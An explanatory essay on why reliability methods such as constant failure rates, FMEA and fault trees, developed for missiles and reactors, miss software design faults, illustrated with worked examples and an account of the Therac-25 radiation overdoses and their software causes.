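# Why hardware-era reliability engineering methods failed for software-intensive systems

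## Random failures, design faults and the origin of reliability engineering

Reliability engineering is the practice of estimating how likely equipment is to keep working and looking for ways to make that more likely. Its main methods date from the three decades after the Second World War, when the United States built ballistic missiles, space rockets and nuclear power stations with more parts than any one engineer could keep in mind. These methods all involve finding out how each part can break, working out what happens to the whole machine if it does, and combining the probabilities.

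Later designers gave software more and more control of such machines. Software does not crack or corrode, but machines it controls have killed patients, and spacecraft it controls have been lost. Engineers who applied the older methods to these machines could get reassuring results shortly before an accident, because the methods rely on assumptions about parts and how they fail. Whether those assumptions hold is now also a question for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

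### Reliability and safety

A failure is an event in which an item stops doing what its specification requires. A fault is a condition that can cause a failure, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line in a program, and it can be present for years before causing one. Reliability is the probability that an item does its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. A hazard is a system state that, together with unfavourable surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. The *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which Boeing engineers wrote in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile, gives a good early definition of safety. It defines safety as freedom from undesired, unscheduled or out-of-sequence events "which jeopardize life, health or property". Such events can occur without any part breaking.

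A system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. Suppose a manufacturer sets the thermostat of a domestic water heater to 70 °C. The heater delivers water at that temperature every morning for fifteen years without a repair, and one morning the water scalds a child. The heater was perfectly reliable but never safe. A second heater has an over-sensitive cut-off that needlessly shuts off the gas twice a week. It is unreliable, since its owner often has to take cold showers, but it is safe, since the tank does not burst and the water burns nobody.

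The second heater can fail without becoming dangerous because a heater has a safe state, which is off. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so a loss of function is usually also a hazard. This may be partly why people so easily confuse reliability with safety.

Missile designers faced a more severe form of the conflict. In 1962 Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, studied how a Minuteman missile could be launched accidentally, and Boeing reprinted parts of the study in its plan. The Launch Enable System was meant partly to make such a launch less likely, but its designers made it fail towards the armed state so that an enemy could not disable the missiles by damaging it. As a result, many different malfunctions would each arm the safety switch on their own, which weakened the protection against accidental launch.

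### The constant failure rate

Reliability engineers need a formula for how the chance of failure grows with time, and the one they use most often is the exponential. Bell's engineers derived it from an imaginary life test. Put N₀ identical devices on test together and count how many, N(t), still work after t hours. The reliability at time t is the surviving share:

R(t) = N(t) / N₀

Next comes the rate at which the survivors are failing, which is the drop in R per hour divided by the R that remains:

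h(t) = −(1/R) · dR/dt

If this rate has the same value λ at every age, the equation has one solution that starts from R(0) = 1:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Bell's example is a circuit with a failure rate of 250 failures per billion hours that has to work for 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years. Then λt = 0.0075, and the probability of failure, 1 − exp(−0.0075), is nearly the same. Out of 10,000 such circuits, about 75 will fail in that time.

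The mean time between failures is 1/λ, here four million hours, or about 457 years. This figure describes how often circuits in a large population fail during their useful life. It doesn't indicate how long that useful life lasts, and nobody expects a single circuit to last 457 years. Under this formula, a circuit that has survived ten years is also as likely to survive the next month as a new one.

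New devices fail often because some leave the factory with a bad weld or a flaw in the material, so manufacturers run them for a while to weed these out. Old devices also fail often, as contacts pit and insulation dries. In between, sound parts fail mostly because of outside disturbances, such as voltage spikes or jolts, which occur regardless of the part's age. A part is as likely to meet a fatal disturbance in its second year as in its fourth. Bell's engineers left the early and late periods out of their model, and justified this by when the equipment entered service and how long it would stay there.

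Parts that wear out needed a further step because their lifetimes cluster around a mean, in a normal distribution. Boeing told its contractors to consider only the period from time zero to three standard deviations before the mean, divide the small probability of failure in that period by its length, and treat the result as a constant rate. The same rate could apply to longer periods, provided that maintenance restored the part to its original condition before the initial period ended.

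If a switch lasts 10,000 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, the chance that it fails in its first 7,000 hours is about 0.00135. That averages about 190 failures per billion hours. The average is correct, but treating it as a constant rate is a convenient approximation, since about 98 per cent of those early failures occur in the last 1,000 of the 7,000 hours. The approximation does little harm when the population is large and the maintenance schedule is strict.

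Bell's engineers warned that people put their faith in such numbers once they exist, "forgetting their shaky foundations". They valued the numbers mainly for showing where a system was weakest.

### Design faults

So far we have discussed random failures, in which a part stops working through wear, breakage or physical disturbance, at a time we can describe only with a probability. A design fault, by contrast, is a mistake in requirements, design or code that is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Standards call the result a "systematic failure". The thermostat setting of 70 °C is a design fault, and every heater of that model has it.

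The heater could have a small computer with a program that stops reading the thermometer on 29 February because the programmer forgot about that date. If 10,000 of these controllers went on test on 1 March 2024 and each ran for Bell's 30,000 hours, the test would end in August 2027 with no failures. From those 300 million hours, an analyst using the exponential formula could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about 10 per billion hours, twenty-five times better than Bell's circuit. All 10,000 controllers would then fail together at the start of 29 February 2028.

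No value of λ describes that, because the survival curve stays flat at 1 and then drops to 0 in one step. A spare controller would not help, because it holds the same program. A better factory would not help either, because every copy is already free of manufacturing defects. If an engineer sets the clock back and lets it reach midnight again, the program fails again. It gives the same wrong answer whenever the same input and state recur, where "state" means everything the program has stored at that moment, including the date.

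A program's failures in service often look irregular. The trigger may be a rare combination of readings, or two signals that arrive in an unusual order, and nobody can predict when those conditions will occur. The randomness comes from the inputs, since the program's response to them is fixed, and a tester who reproduces the conditions exactly will reproduce the failure. Engineers have argued for decades over whether this justifies quoting a failure probability for software.

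Hardware has also always had design faults. A mistake in a wiring diagram is repeated in every cabinet built from it. Software differs in having only design faults, leaving aside those of the computer it runs on.

### The missile, the rocket and the reactor

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is usually considered the oldest of the methods. It lists how each part can fail and traces the effects upward through the system. It is usually dated to 9 November 1949, when the US military is supposed to have issued a procedure numbered MIL-P-1629, but the evidence for that date is thin. The trade magazine Quality Digest counted 2024 as the method's 75th year but noted that writers disagree about both the year and the inventor. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, the user Jimmy123 asked who had ever seen the 1949 document, and nobody in the thread could produce it.

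The late 1940s may well be the right date for the origin of failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), but the date rests on sources repeating it, and official documents do not settle it. The cover of the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) lists two standards that it replaces, from 1974 and 1977. A US Army manual, whose text appears in PPI's *FMECA for C4ISR Facilities*, credited the method to NASA, which did not exist before 1958.

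*Component Failure Effect on Systems* (Parkhill and Pauperas, 1963) presented techniques for tracing how a component's failure affects a system as complex as the Saturn rocket. Parkhill and Pauperas, reliability analysts at the Douglas aircraft company, gave the paper at a Los Angeles seminar on the reliability of space vehicles in December 1963.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of basic events that cause it. According to Ericson's (1999) slides on the method's history, H. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed it with A. Mearns around 1961 for the Air Force's evaluation of the Minuteman launch controls. Bell's report is dated 15 September 1962. Dave Haasl at Boeing recognized the method's value in 1963, and Boeing applied it to the whole missile system from 1964. The first technical papers appeared at a conference in Seattle in June 1965.

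NASA, by contrast, avoided quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, relying instead on FMEA and other methods that produce no overall probability. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) attributes this to an early calculation in which the chance of mission success came out unacceptably low.

The largest early exercise concerned nuclear power. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor the commission had recruited to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to combine fault trees with more powerful computers and a growing stock of operating data.

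The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result in 1975 as WASH-1400, the report number engineers still use for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* lists its publication among the agency's first acts. The later historical account in NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* says the three-year, $3 million project improved the fault-tree method far beyond earlier efforts. It also says that limited data made the calculations uncertain, and that the team presented its very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data supported. The method still spread. From 1975 Haasl helped teach it to more than 200 NRC staff and contractors, and the course grew into the agency's fault tree handbook.

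### Why the methods worked, and what they assumed

The branches of the Minuteman fault trees in the Bell study end in relays, switches, transistor amplifiers and magnetic logic gates. Physical parts like these suit the methods well. A relay can fail in few ways other than sticking open or sticking closed, so a list of its failure modes is short and nearly complete. The same type of relay was used in hundreds of places, so engineers could gather statistics on its failures, and Boeing kept a document of failure rates for Minuteman's electronic parts. The circuits were simple enough to draw and trace by hand. Engineers could hope to find most design mistakes in review and testing, which left broken parts as their main concern.

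Bell's engineers treated even false data as a random failure. To estimate how likely a launch code was to form by accident, they modeled the data as a stream of random ones and zeros. They calculated a probability of 5.6 in 100,000 that a 56-bit code would appear, for ten launch sites over ten years. They called the model artificial, but it is sensible for noise on a cable. It doesn't suit a program with a design fault, which can send the correct code at the wrong time.

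The methods depend on three assumptions. The first is that parts fail at random. Boeing included this in the ground rules of its Minuteman analysis, and it was nearly true for relays.

The second assumption is that failures are independent, so the probability of two occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. Two parts that each fail once in a thousand missions should then fail together once in a million. If a single cause can disable both, the true figure can be as high as one in a thousand. When the same event appeared in two branches of a fault tree, Bell's engineers simplified the algebra so that it counted once. This corrects only for shared causes that someone has already included in the tree.

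The last assumption is that a system is safe if its parts do not fail. Another of Boeing's ground rules was to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Bell's engineers explained their method with a household water heater, whose tank bursts if the relief valve and at least one of the thermometer, the controller and the gas valve fail. If all four work, the fault tree shows no way for the tank to burst. Boeing's engineers knew that designs could be at fault, and they used the term "safety item" for a deficiency in design, procedures or operations that creates a hazard. A careful analyst might notice one while drawing the tree. But if the analyst puts a scalded child at the top of the tree instead of a burst tank, the events below are still part failures, such as broken thermostats and stuck valves. The tree misses the case where every part works but the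 child is scalded because someone set the heater to 70 °C.

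## Failure mode analysis and fault trees

An FMEA starts from a failed part, while a fault tree for the same machine starts from the accident. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains both methods. Two decades later, NASA described it as the leading source on how to do fault tree analysis.

### FMEA, one failure at a time

For example, a bath in a nursing home might have a dial on which a carer chooses the temperature and a mixing valve that blends hot and cold water to match. An interlock, a device that stops a machine when conditions become unsafe, shuts off the water if it is hotter than 45 °C. An electric pump keeps the water moving.

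The analysts first list the parts. For each part, they list the ways it can fail, called failure modes, and trace the effect of each on the bath. They then usually score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article on the method's use in health care, adds two preparatory steps: assembling a team from several disciplines and drawing a flowchart of the process.

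Three rows for the bath might look like this, with scores chosen for illustration:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the bath | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing valve | Sticks with too much hot water | Interlock shuts off the water and the resident has to wait | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Interlock | Does not shut off hot water | None while the mixing valve works | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
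| Pump insulation | Breaks down | Resident gets an electric shock | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The analyst fills in each row as if everything else works. The row for a stuck mixing valve therefore lists only a delayed bath, because the interlock still works, and the row for a dead interlock lists no effect. If both fail, the water scalds the resident, but no row lists scalding, and the interlock ranks last.

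Analysts examine one failure at a time because there are too many combinations to examine. A machine with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million groups of three. Vesely and colleagues call identifying every combination "a truly Herculean task". They describe a table that crosses every failure with every other, but consider it feasible only for fairly simple systems. Engineers on NERVA, an American nuclear rocket project, used a less laborious method, giving separate categories to faults that would become critical or catastrophic if a second fault followed.

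Analyzing single failures can still reveal a lot, particularly in systems with redundant parts. Vesely and colleagues describe two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If either can carry the signal alone and they fail independently, the pair should fail once in a million. But only nine in ten amplifier failures are open circuits, which do no harm while the other amplifier works. One in twenty is a short circuit, which disables the pair. The remaining one in twenty covers 28 rarer modes, which Vesely and colleagues cautiously assume would also disable the pair. If a tenth of each amplifier's failures disable the pair, the probability of losing it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first estimate.

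The last column of the bath table is the risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three scores. It runs from 1 to 1,000, and analysts deal with the highest numbers first. An electric shock that could kill gets the same RPN, 60, as a delayed bath. The scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so it is unclear what the product means. If the team had scored the delay's severity 2 instead of 3, the order of severities would be the same, but the delay's RPN would drop to 40, breaking the tie. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 different products are possible and the next one below 1,000 is 900. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

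Analysts using the joint handbook of the American and German car industries no longer multiply the three scores. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide, they instead look up the scores together in a table, so that low scores on the other two cannot cancel out a high severity.

### Building a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, which for the bath could be "water above 45 °C reaches the resident". If the top event is too general, the tree becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the tree leaves out much of the system. The analyst writes down the immediate causes of the top event, then the causes of those, and usually stops at parts with known failure rates.

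Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.

The analyst has to trace a failure back to its causes in small steps. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a pump that fills a pressure tank in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then cut the current to a relay, whose contacts open and stop the pump. If the switch fails, a timer should cut the current instead. Students who draw this tree tend to jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and miss the relay. If its contacts weld shut, the pump keeps running whatever the switch and the timer do. This failure accounts for 86 per cent of the probability of a burst.

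The analyst uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were missing. The pressure tank has five: relay failure alone, tank failure alone, and three pairs that each include failure of the pressure switch. All the events in a cut set must occur to cause the top event, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. Any one cut set is enough, so the analyst adds up the products. Here the relay contributes 30 in a million, the tank 5 in a million, and the three pairs together only about 16 in a billion. The sum slightly overstates the probability of the top event because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but the difference is negligible for rare events.

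After this analysis, Vesely and colleagues remark that the system has a much more serious design error. The timer monitors the controls when it should monitor the pressure. They say the obvious improvement is to fit a relief valve and remove the timer. They found this error by thinking about the design, and none of the five cut sets contains it.

### A worked example

Suppose that the bath water comes out too hot in 1 bath in 10,000. An OR gate divides this into the carer turning the dial too far (6 in 100,000) and the mixing valve sticking (4 in 100,000). Suppose also that the interlock is out of order in 1 bath in 1,000. Call the wrong setting W and the failed interlock F. An AND gate joins them, and if they are independent:

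P(top event) = P(W) × P(F) = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The interlock's 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order depends on how often its parts physically fail and how often it is tested. If the parts fail at a constant rate λ and a technician tests the interlock every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the interlock is out of order about λT/2 of the time. With a monthly test, 1 in 1,000 corresponds to about 2,800 failures per billion hours. At the same failure rate, a weekly test would reduce the chance to about 1 in 4,300.

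Now let one program control both the mixing valve and the interlock. Suppose that in 1 bath in 100,000 a programming error, E, makes it do both jobs wrongly. E then belongs on both sides of the AND gate, since the water is too hot if W or E occurs and the shut-off fails if F or E occurs. With + for OR and · for AND, the top event is:

(W + E) · (F + E) = W·F + W·E + E·F + E·E = E + W·F

E·E is the same as E, and the terms W·E and E·F drop out because E is sufficient without W or F. The wrong setting and the failed interlock are still a minimal cut set, but E is now one by itself:

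P(top event) ≈ 1/100,000 + 1/10,000,000 ≈ 1/100,000

The bath is now about a hundred times more dangerous, although the programming error is ten times rarer than a wrong setting and a hundred times rarer than a failed interlock. To keep the risk from more than doubling, the error could occur in at most 1 bath in 10 million.

This algebra works only if the analyst puts the same event on both sides. If the analyst instead writes "program makes the water too hot" on one side and "program does not shut off the water" on the other, gives each a probability of 1 in 100,000, and treats them as independent, the result is 0.00011 × 0.00101, or about 1.1 in 10 million. The computer then appears to have made almost no difference.

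Vesely and colleagues knew that dependence between components could ruin a calculation. They suggest labeling each component with what it has in common with others. Their 13 example categories include manufacturer, location, temperature, maintenance and dirt, but not a shared program. They also warn that a system with a calculated result such as 10⁻¹⁶ will fail at a much higher rate "in a way not considered".

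### Software as a box in the diagram

A valve, like a relay, has few failure modes: it can stick open, stick closed, leak or burst. Engineers also have figures for how often physical parts fail. Vesely and colleagues reproduce a table from WASH-1400 in which a pump fails to start about once in 1,000 attempts, with a range of 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. This estimate is precise enough for a fault tree, where only the order of magnitude matters.

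The bath's program has no comparable list. Suppose it sends the mixing valve a whole-number position from 0 to 100 once a second. In ten minutes it sends 600 positions, which could form more than 10¹²⁰⁰ different sequences. Which of them are dangerous depends on how hot the supply is and how full the bath is. An analyst could shorten the list to "too hot", "too cold", "too late" and "nothing", but these describe the program's effect on the bath, not what went wrong inside the program. With a valve, the analyst can trace the effect to a physical cause. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a corroded stem binds, so the valve cannot open and no fuel reaches an engine. An engineer can inspect the stem for corrosion, but a programmer who knows only that the water was "too hot" has no particular place to look.

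The program's figure of 1 in 100,000 has no physical source either, and repeating the same test every week does not lower it the way it does for the interlock.

Suppose the programming error is that, when the thermometer sends an error signal, the program keeps using the last temperature it received. An analyst who knew this could base the probability on a physical event by finding out how often thermometers send error signals while a bath is filling, but would have the program corrected instead.

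### Software FMEA and software fault trees

Engineers have adapted both methods to analyze the internal workings of programs. NIST, the US standards institute, covered the two adaptations in a review of eight hazard analysis techniques for high-integrity software.

In a software FMEA, the "parts" are modules or variables, and the failure modes are faults such as a missing, wrong or late value. For the bath, the analyst might suppose that the stored temperature is too low. The program would then let in more hot water and keep the outlet open, because both decisions use the same stored number. The analyst can find this shared weakness from a single row, but can't tell from it how the stored temperature could become too low, or whether it ever does.

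There is no single agreed way to do failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Haapanen and Helminen (2002), in *Failure mode and effects analysis of software-based automation systems*, noted that its popularity had led to many different interpretations, practices and standards. Their institute, VTT in Finland, later compared published lists of software failure modes with design problems that model checking had found in its customers' projects. In model checking, a computer searches the states that a model of the program can reach, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how the program might go wrong. The analyst still has to choose which hardware failures to include, and VTT's case studies took a limited set of these from a risk assessment.

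Leveson and Harvey (1983), in *Analyzing Software Safety*, applied fault trees to software. *Safety and Ada* gives a plain account of the procedure. The analyst lists the hazards, assumes that each has occurred, and works backwards through the software to see how it could have happened. Ideally the analyst finds that it could not. The part of the bath program that operates the outlet might read:

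```
if the thermometer sends a number:
    reading = that number
if reading > 45:
    close the outlet
else:
    open the outlet
```

If the outlet is open and the water is at 60 °C, the reading must be wrong, because the last four lines open the outlet only if the reading is 45 or less. The first two lines update the reading only when the thermometer sends a number. If it sends an error signal instead, the reading keeps its old value. If that value was 20, the outlet stays open however hot the water gets.

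The remedy is to close the outlet whenever there is no fresh reading. The analyst then goes through the program again and finds that the outlet can be open only if the thermometer has just sent a reading of 45 or less. With the water at 60 °C, such a reading means the thermometer is faulty. These lines can no longer cause the hazard on their own, and the remaining path ends at hardware with known failure modes.

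Johnson, in *Software Fault Trees*, likens software fault tree analysis to theorem proving and calls it a "weakest precondition" approach. The analyst works out the least that must be true before a program statement runs for a given result to follow, using a ready-made template for each kind of statement. Leveson, Cha and Shimeall (1991), in *Safety verification of Ada programs using software fault trees*, extended the technique to Ada, a language that many safety-critical projects were using or planning to use. Ada programs can do several things at once and have special routines for handling errors, and both features make it harder to trace a result back to its cause.

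One limitation is the amount of work, since even the six lines above took two rounds of reasoning. The proof also covers only the hazards on the analyst's list. If the list doesn't include "resident becomes too cold", nobody will trace what happens to someone sitting in cooling water after the outlet has closed. The proof also assumes that the 45 °C limit is safe. If a resident's skin burns at a lower temperature, the program will pass the analysis and the water will still injure them. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that a system can meet its requirements and still be in an unsafe state, and that the developers of a complex system are unlikely to identify every such state before the system enters service.

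### Events the analyst thinks of

Defenders of fault trees reply that a tree can contain any event the analyst thinks of, including a programming error or a badly chosen temperature limit. Vesely and colleagues support this with a definition that covers hardware failures, human errors and "any other pertinent events". They use the term "command fault" for a component that works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, usually because it received a wrong signal. Their examples include a drawbridge that suddenly lifts because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment, and a Civil War battle in which General Beauregard sent three messengers with successive versions of an order, and all three arrived, but out of sequence. By 1981 at the latest, then, fault trees could represent accidents in which no part broke. They are still widely used, and *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters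 and Stoelinga, 2015) mentions power plants, aircraft, data centers and web shops.

Under that reply, the analyst still has to think of the event first. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a tree contains only the faults the analyst considers most credible. This hardly mattered for relays, which have short lists of failure modes. But when a command fault leads back to a program, the analyst has no such list of reasons why the program sent the wrong command. The analyst may also leave the software out entirely, as happened in the fault tree for the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. An analyst who left the programming error out of the bath's tree would calculate a risk of 1 in 10 million, and nobody could tell from that figure that the true risk was a hundred times higher.

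## The Therac-25 overdoses and the fault tree that left out software

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine. Its weakness was that the same computer moved the equipment that made the beam safe and checked that the equipment was in place. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. There was never an official investigation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators, but they could find out little about how the manufacturer had developed the software.

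### Two treatments from one beam

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to give two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumors, it sent a beam of electrons straight into the patient. For deeper ones, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times greater, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays, called the flattener, also absorbed most of them.

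A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments. In the electron position, magnets spread the weaker beam over a safe area. In the X-ray position, the target and the flattener stood in the beam's path. In the field-light position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main hazard was the strong beam coming on without the flattener in place. Three microswitches signaled the turntable's position to the computer.

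AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were existing accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and both kept their hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and moved many of the checks into software. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) attributes the decision to cost. One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program, and AECL reused Therac-20 routines for the electron mode.

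### The 1983 fault tree

AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree in March 1983, a few months after the commercial version became available. Leveson reproduces the company's assumptions about the computer in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety. AECL assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying, which is true but does not rule out design faults. It attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances from alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

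Under these assumptions, the analysts treated the computer as another hardware component. The fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and the computer selecting the wrong mode a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL's report justified neither number. Probabilities that small might be plausible for a stray particle flipping exactly the wrong bit, but they did not cover programming errors, which the analysts had already excluded. Because the tree still included the computer and gave its failures such low probabilities, a reader could easily have concluded that AECL had dealt with the software.

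### The six overdoses

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a single treatment usually delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The doses below are later estimates, and Leveson and Turner warn that nobody can determine the exact figures.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
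| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | AECL considered an overdose impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip | Failed microswitch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Lower than in 1987 | Survived, after skin grafts | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralyzed; died after five months | Electric shock |
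| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks | Fast editing of the prescription |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications; already terminally ill | Hardware, then a software fault |

In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", as she normally did after such a pause. She did this four times, and the display showed "no dose" each time. Then the machine shut down fully, and a technician came and found nothing wrong. Six other patients received treatment on it later that day.

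The first patient overdosed in Tyler was lying face down for his ninth treatment when he felt something like an electric shock. The operator could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed "P" as he was getting up to look for help, and the beam hit him again. Her screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The instruments that measured the dose had become saturated, so the displayed dose was far too low.

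### Editing within eight seconds

Both Tyler patients were due for electron treatment, but each time the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed, and corrected it to "e". The result depended on how quickly she made the correction.

The program ran several tasks at once, and they communicated through shared variables. One two-byte variable held the chosen mode and energy. A task that positioned the turntable read one of the bytes, and a data-entry routine read the other to set the strength of the beam. The accident went like this:

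1. The operator typed "x", accepted the remaining values by pressing return several times, and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine looked up the settings for an X-ray beam and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The routine was meant to watch for edits during this time. It did so only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag after the first of several short delays.
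4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. The turntable moved to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found data entry marked as complete, and ended. It had never registered the change, so the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

The screen now showed electron mode and "beam ready". When the operator pressed "B", the strong beam came on without the flattener. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several concurrent actions finishes first. The program also recorded completion incorrectly. It recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, although the cursor might since have moved away.

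*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) uses the case as an example of a design fault whose effects look random to an outsider. The irregularity came largely from differences in how fast operators typed. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger the fault than new ones, and a careful engineer testing the machine slowly would never have seen it.

### A counter that returned to zero

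The second Yakima accident, in 1987, had a different cause. The operator used the turntable's field-light position to line up the patient, then pressed a "set" button that should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

While the program waited for the machine to be ready, it ran a set-up routine several hundred times. A variable called Class3 indicated whether the turntable's position still needed checking: zero meant "no" and any other value meant "yes". To keep it from being zero, the routine added one to it on every pass. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 gives 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

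Usually this had no consequence, since the next pass set Class3 to 1 and the check resumed. In Yakima the operator pressed "set" when the variable was zero. The program did not detect that the mirror was still in the beam's path, and it turned on the full beam with neither target nor magnets in place. AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

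### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. The center used the machine for teaching, and whenever a new class started, fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Then the trouble disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so Borger tried different editing sequences and found that certain ones blew the fuses. The Therac-20 had the same programming error that had killed the patients in Tyler, but a protective circuit kept its beam from turning on.

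The hospital saw this as a nuisance that looked like unreliable hardware. According to *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016), nobody reported such events to the designers of the Therac-25, and the Therac-20's good record led people to consider its software free of faults. That record depended on both the software and the interlocks. AECL left the interlocks out of the Therac-25, so the Therac-20's years of safe use were no longer evidence that the new machine was safe. Engineers later made a similar mistake when they reused Ariane 4 software in the Ariane 5 rocket.

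### The search for a broken part

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction. They suspected that one of the turntable's microswitches had failed briefly. When they wired in that error, they found that a single broken switch line could give the computer an ambiguous turntable position. They redesigned the switch signals to tolerate one failure and added a software check for turntable movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. In its final report on the incident to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company admitted that it could only suspect the cause.

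Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the probability of a failed microswitch, typically 10⁻⁵, by the probabilities for the other interlocks. Such a calculation would give the claimed result. If a false position reading once required one switch failure and now required two independent failures, its probability would drop from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰.

But a better position signal does not help when the program skips the check that uses it. After the second Yakima accident, Ed Miller of the FDA thought the same thing had probably happened in Hamilton. If, for illustration, the program dangerously skipped the check in 1 treatment in 10,000, the new switches would have reduced the total risk from 11 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000, or by about 9 per cent.

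The claimed improvement also made later evidence of a malfunction harder to believe. AECL modified the Yakima machine in early September 1985, and in December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered her chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL answered their inquiry with two pages of reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned after such an improvement in safety.

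In Tyler, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not produce Malfunction 54, and suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found no such problem. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and the second Tyler patient received his overdose four days later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated her entries until they could make the message appear, and found that it depended on how fast they typed. AECL's engineer could reproduce it only after Hager told him to type faster.

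Hager made progress by investigating what the operator had done, while AECL had been looking for a broken part. Its assumption that hardware was at fault was hard to disprove because, as Leveson and Turner point out, if a machine keeps no record of its signals, engineers can always blame a software error on a brief hardware failure, such as a momentary wrong reading from a sensor. After the last accident, AECL again spent a week checking hardware before examining the program.

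### Which causes mattered most

Better error messages would have spared some patients a second exposure. "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose had been too high or too low, but the operators' manual did not explain the code. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, so operators learned to press "P" to continue. But no error message could have saved the second Tyler patient, who died after a single exposure.

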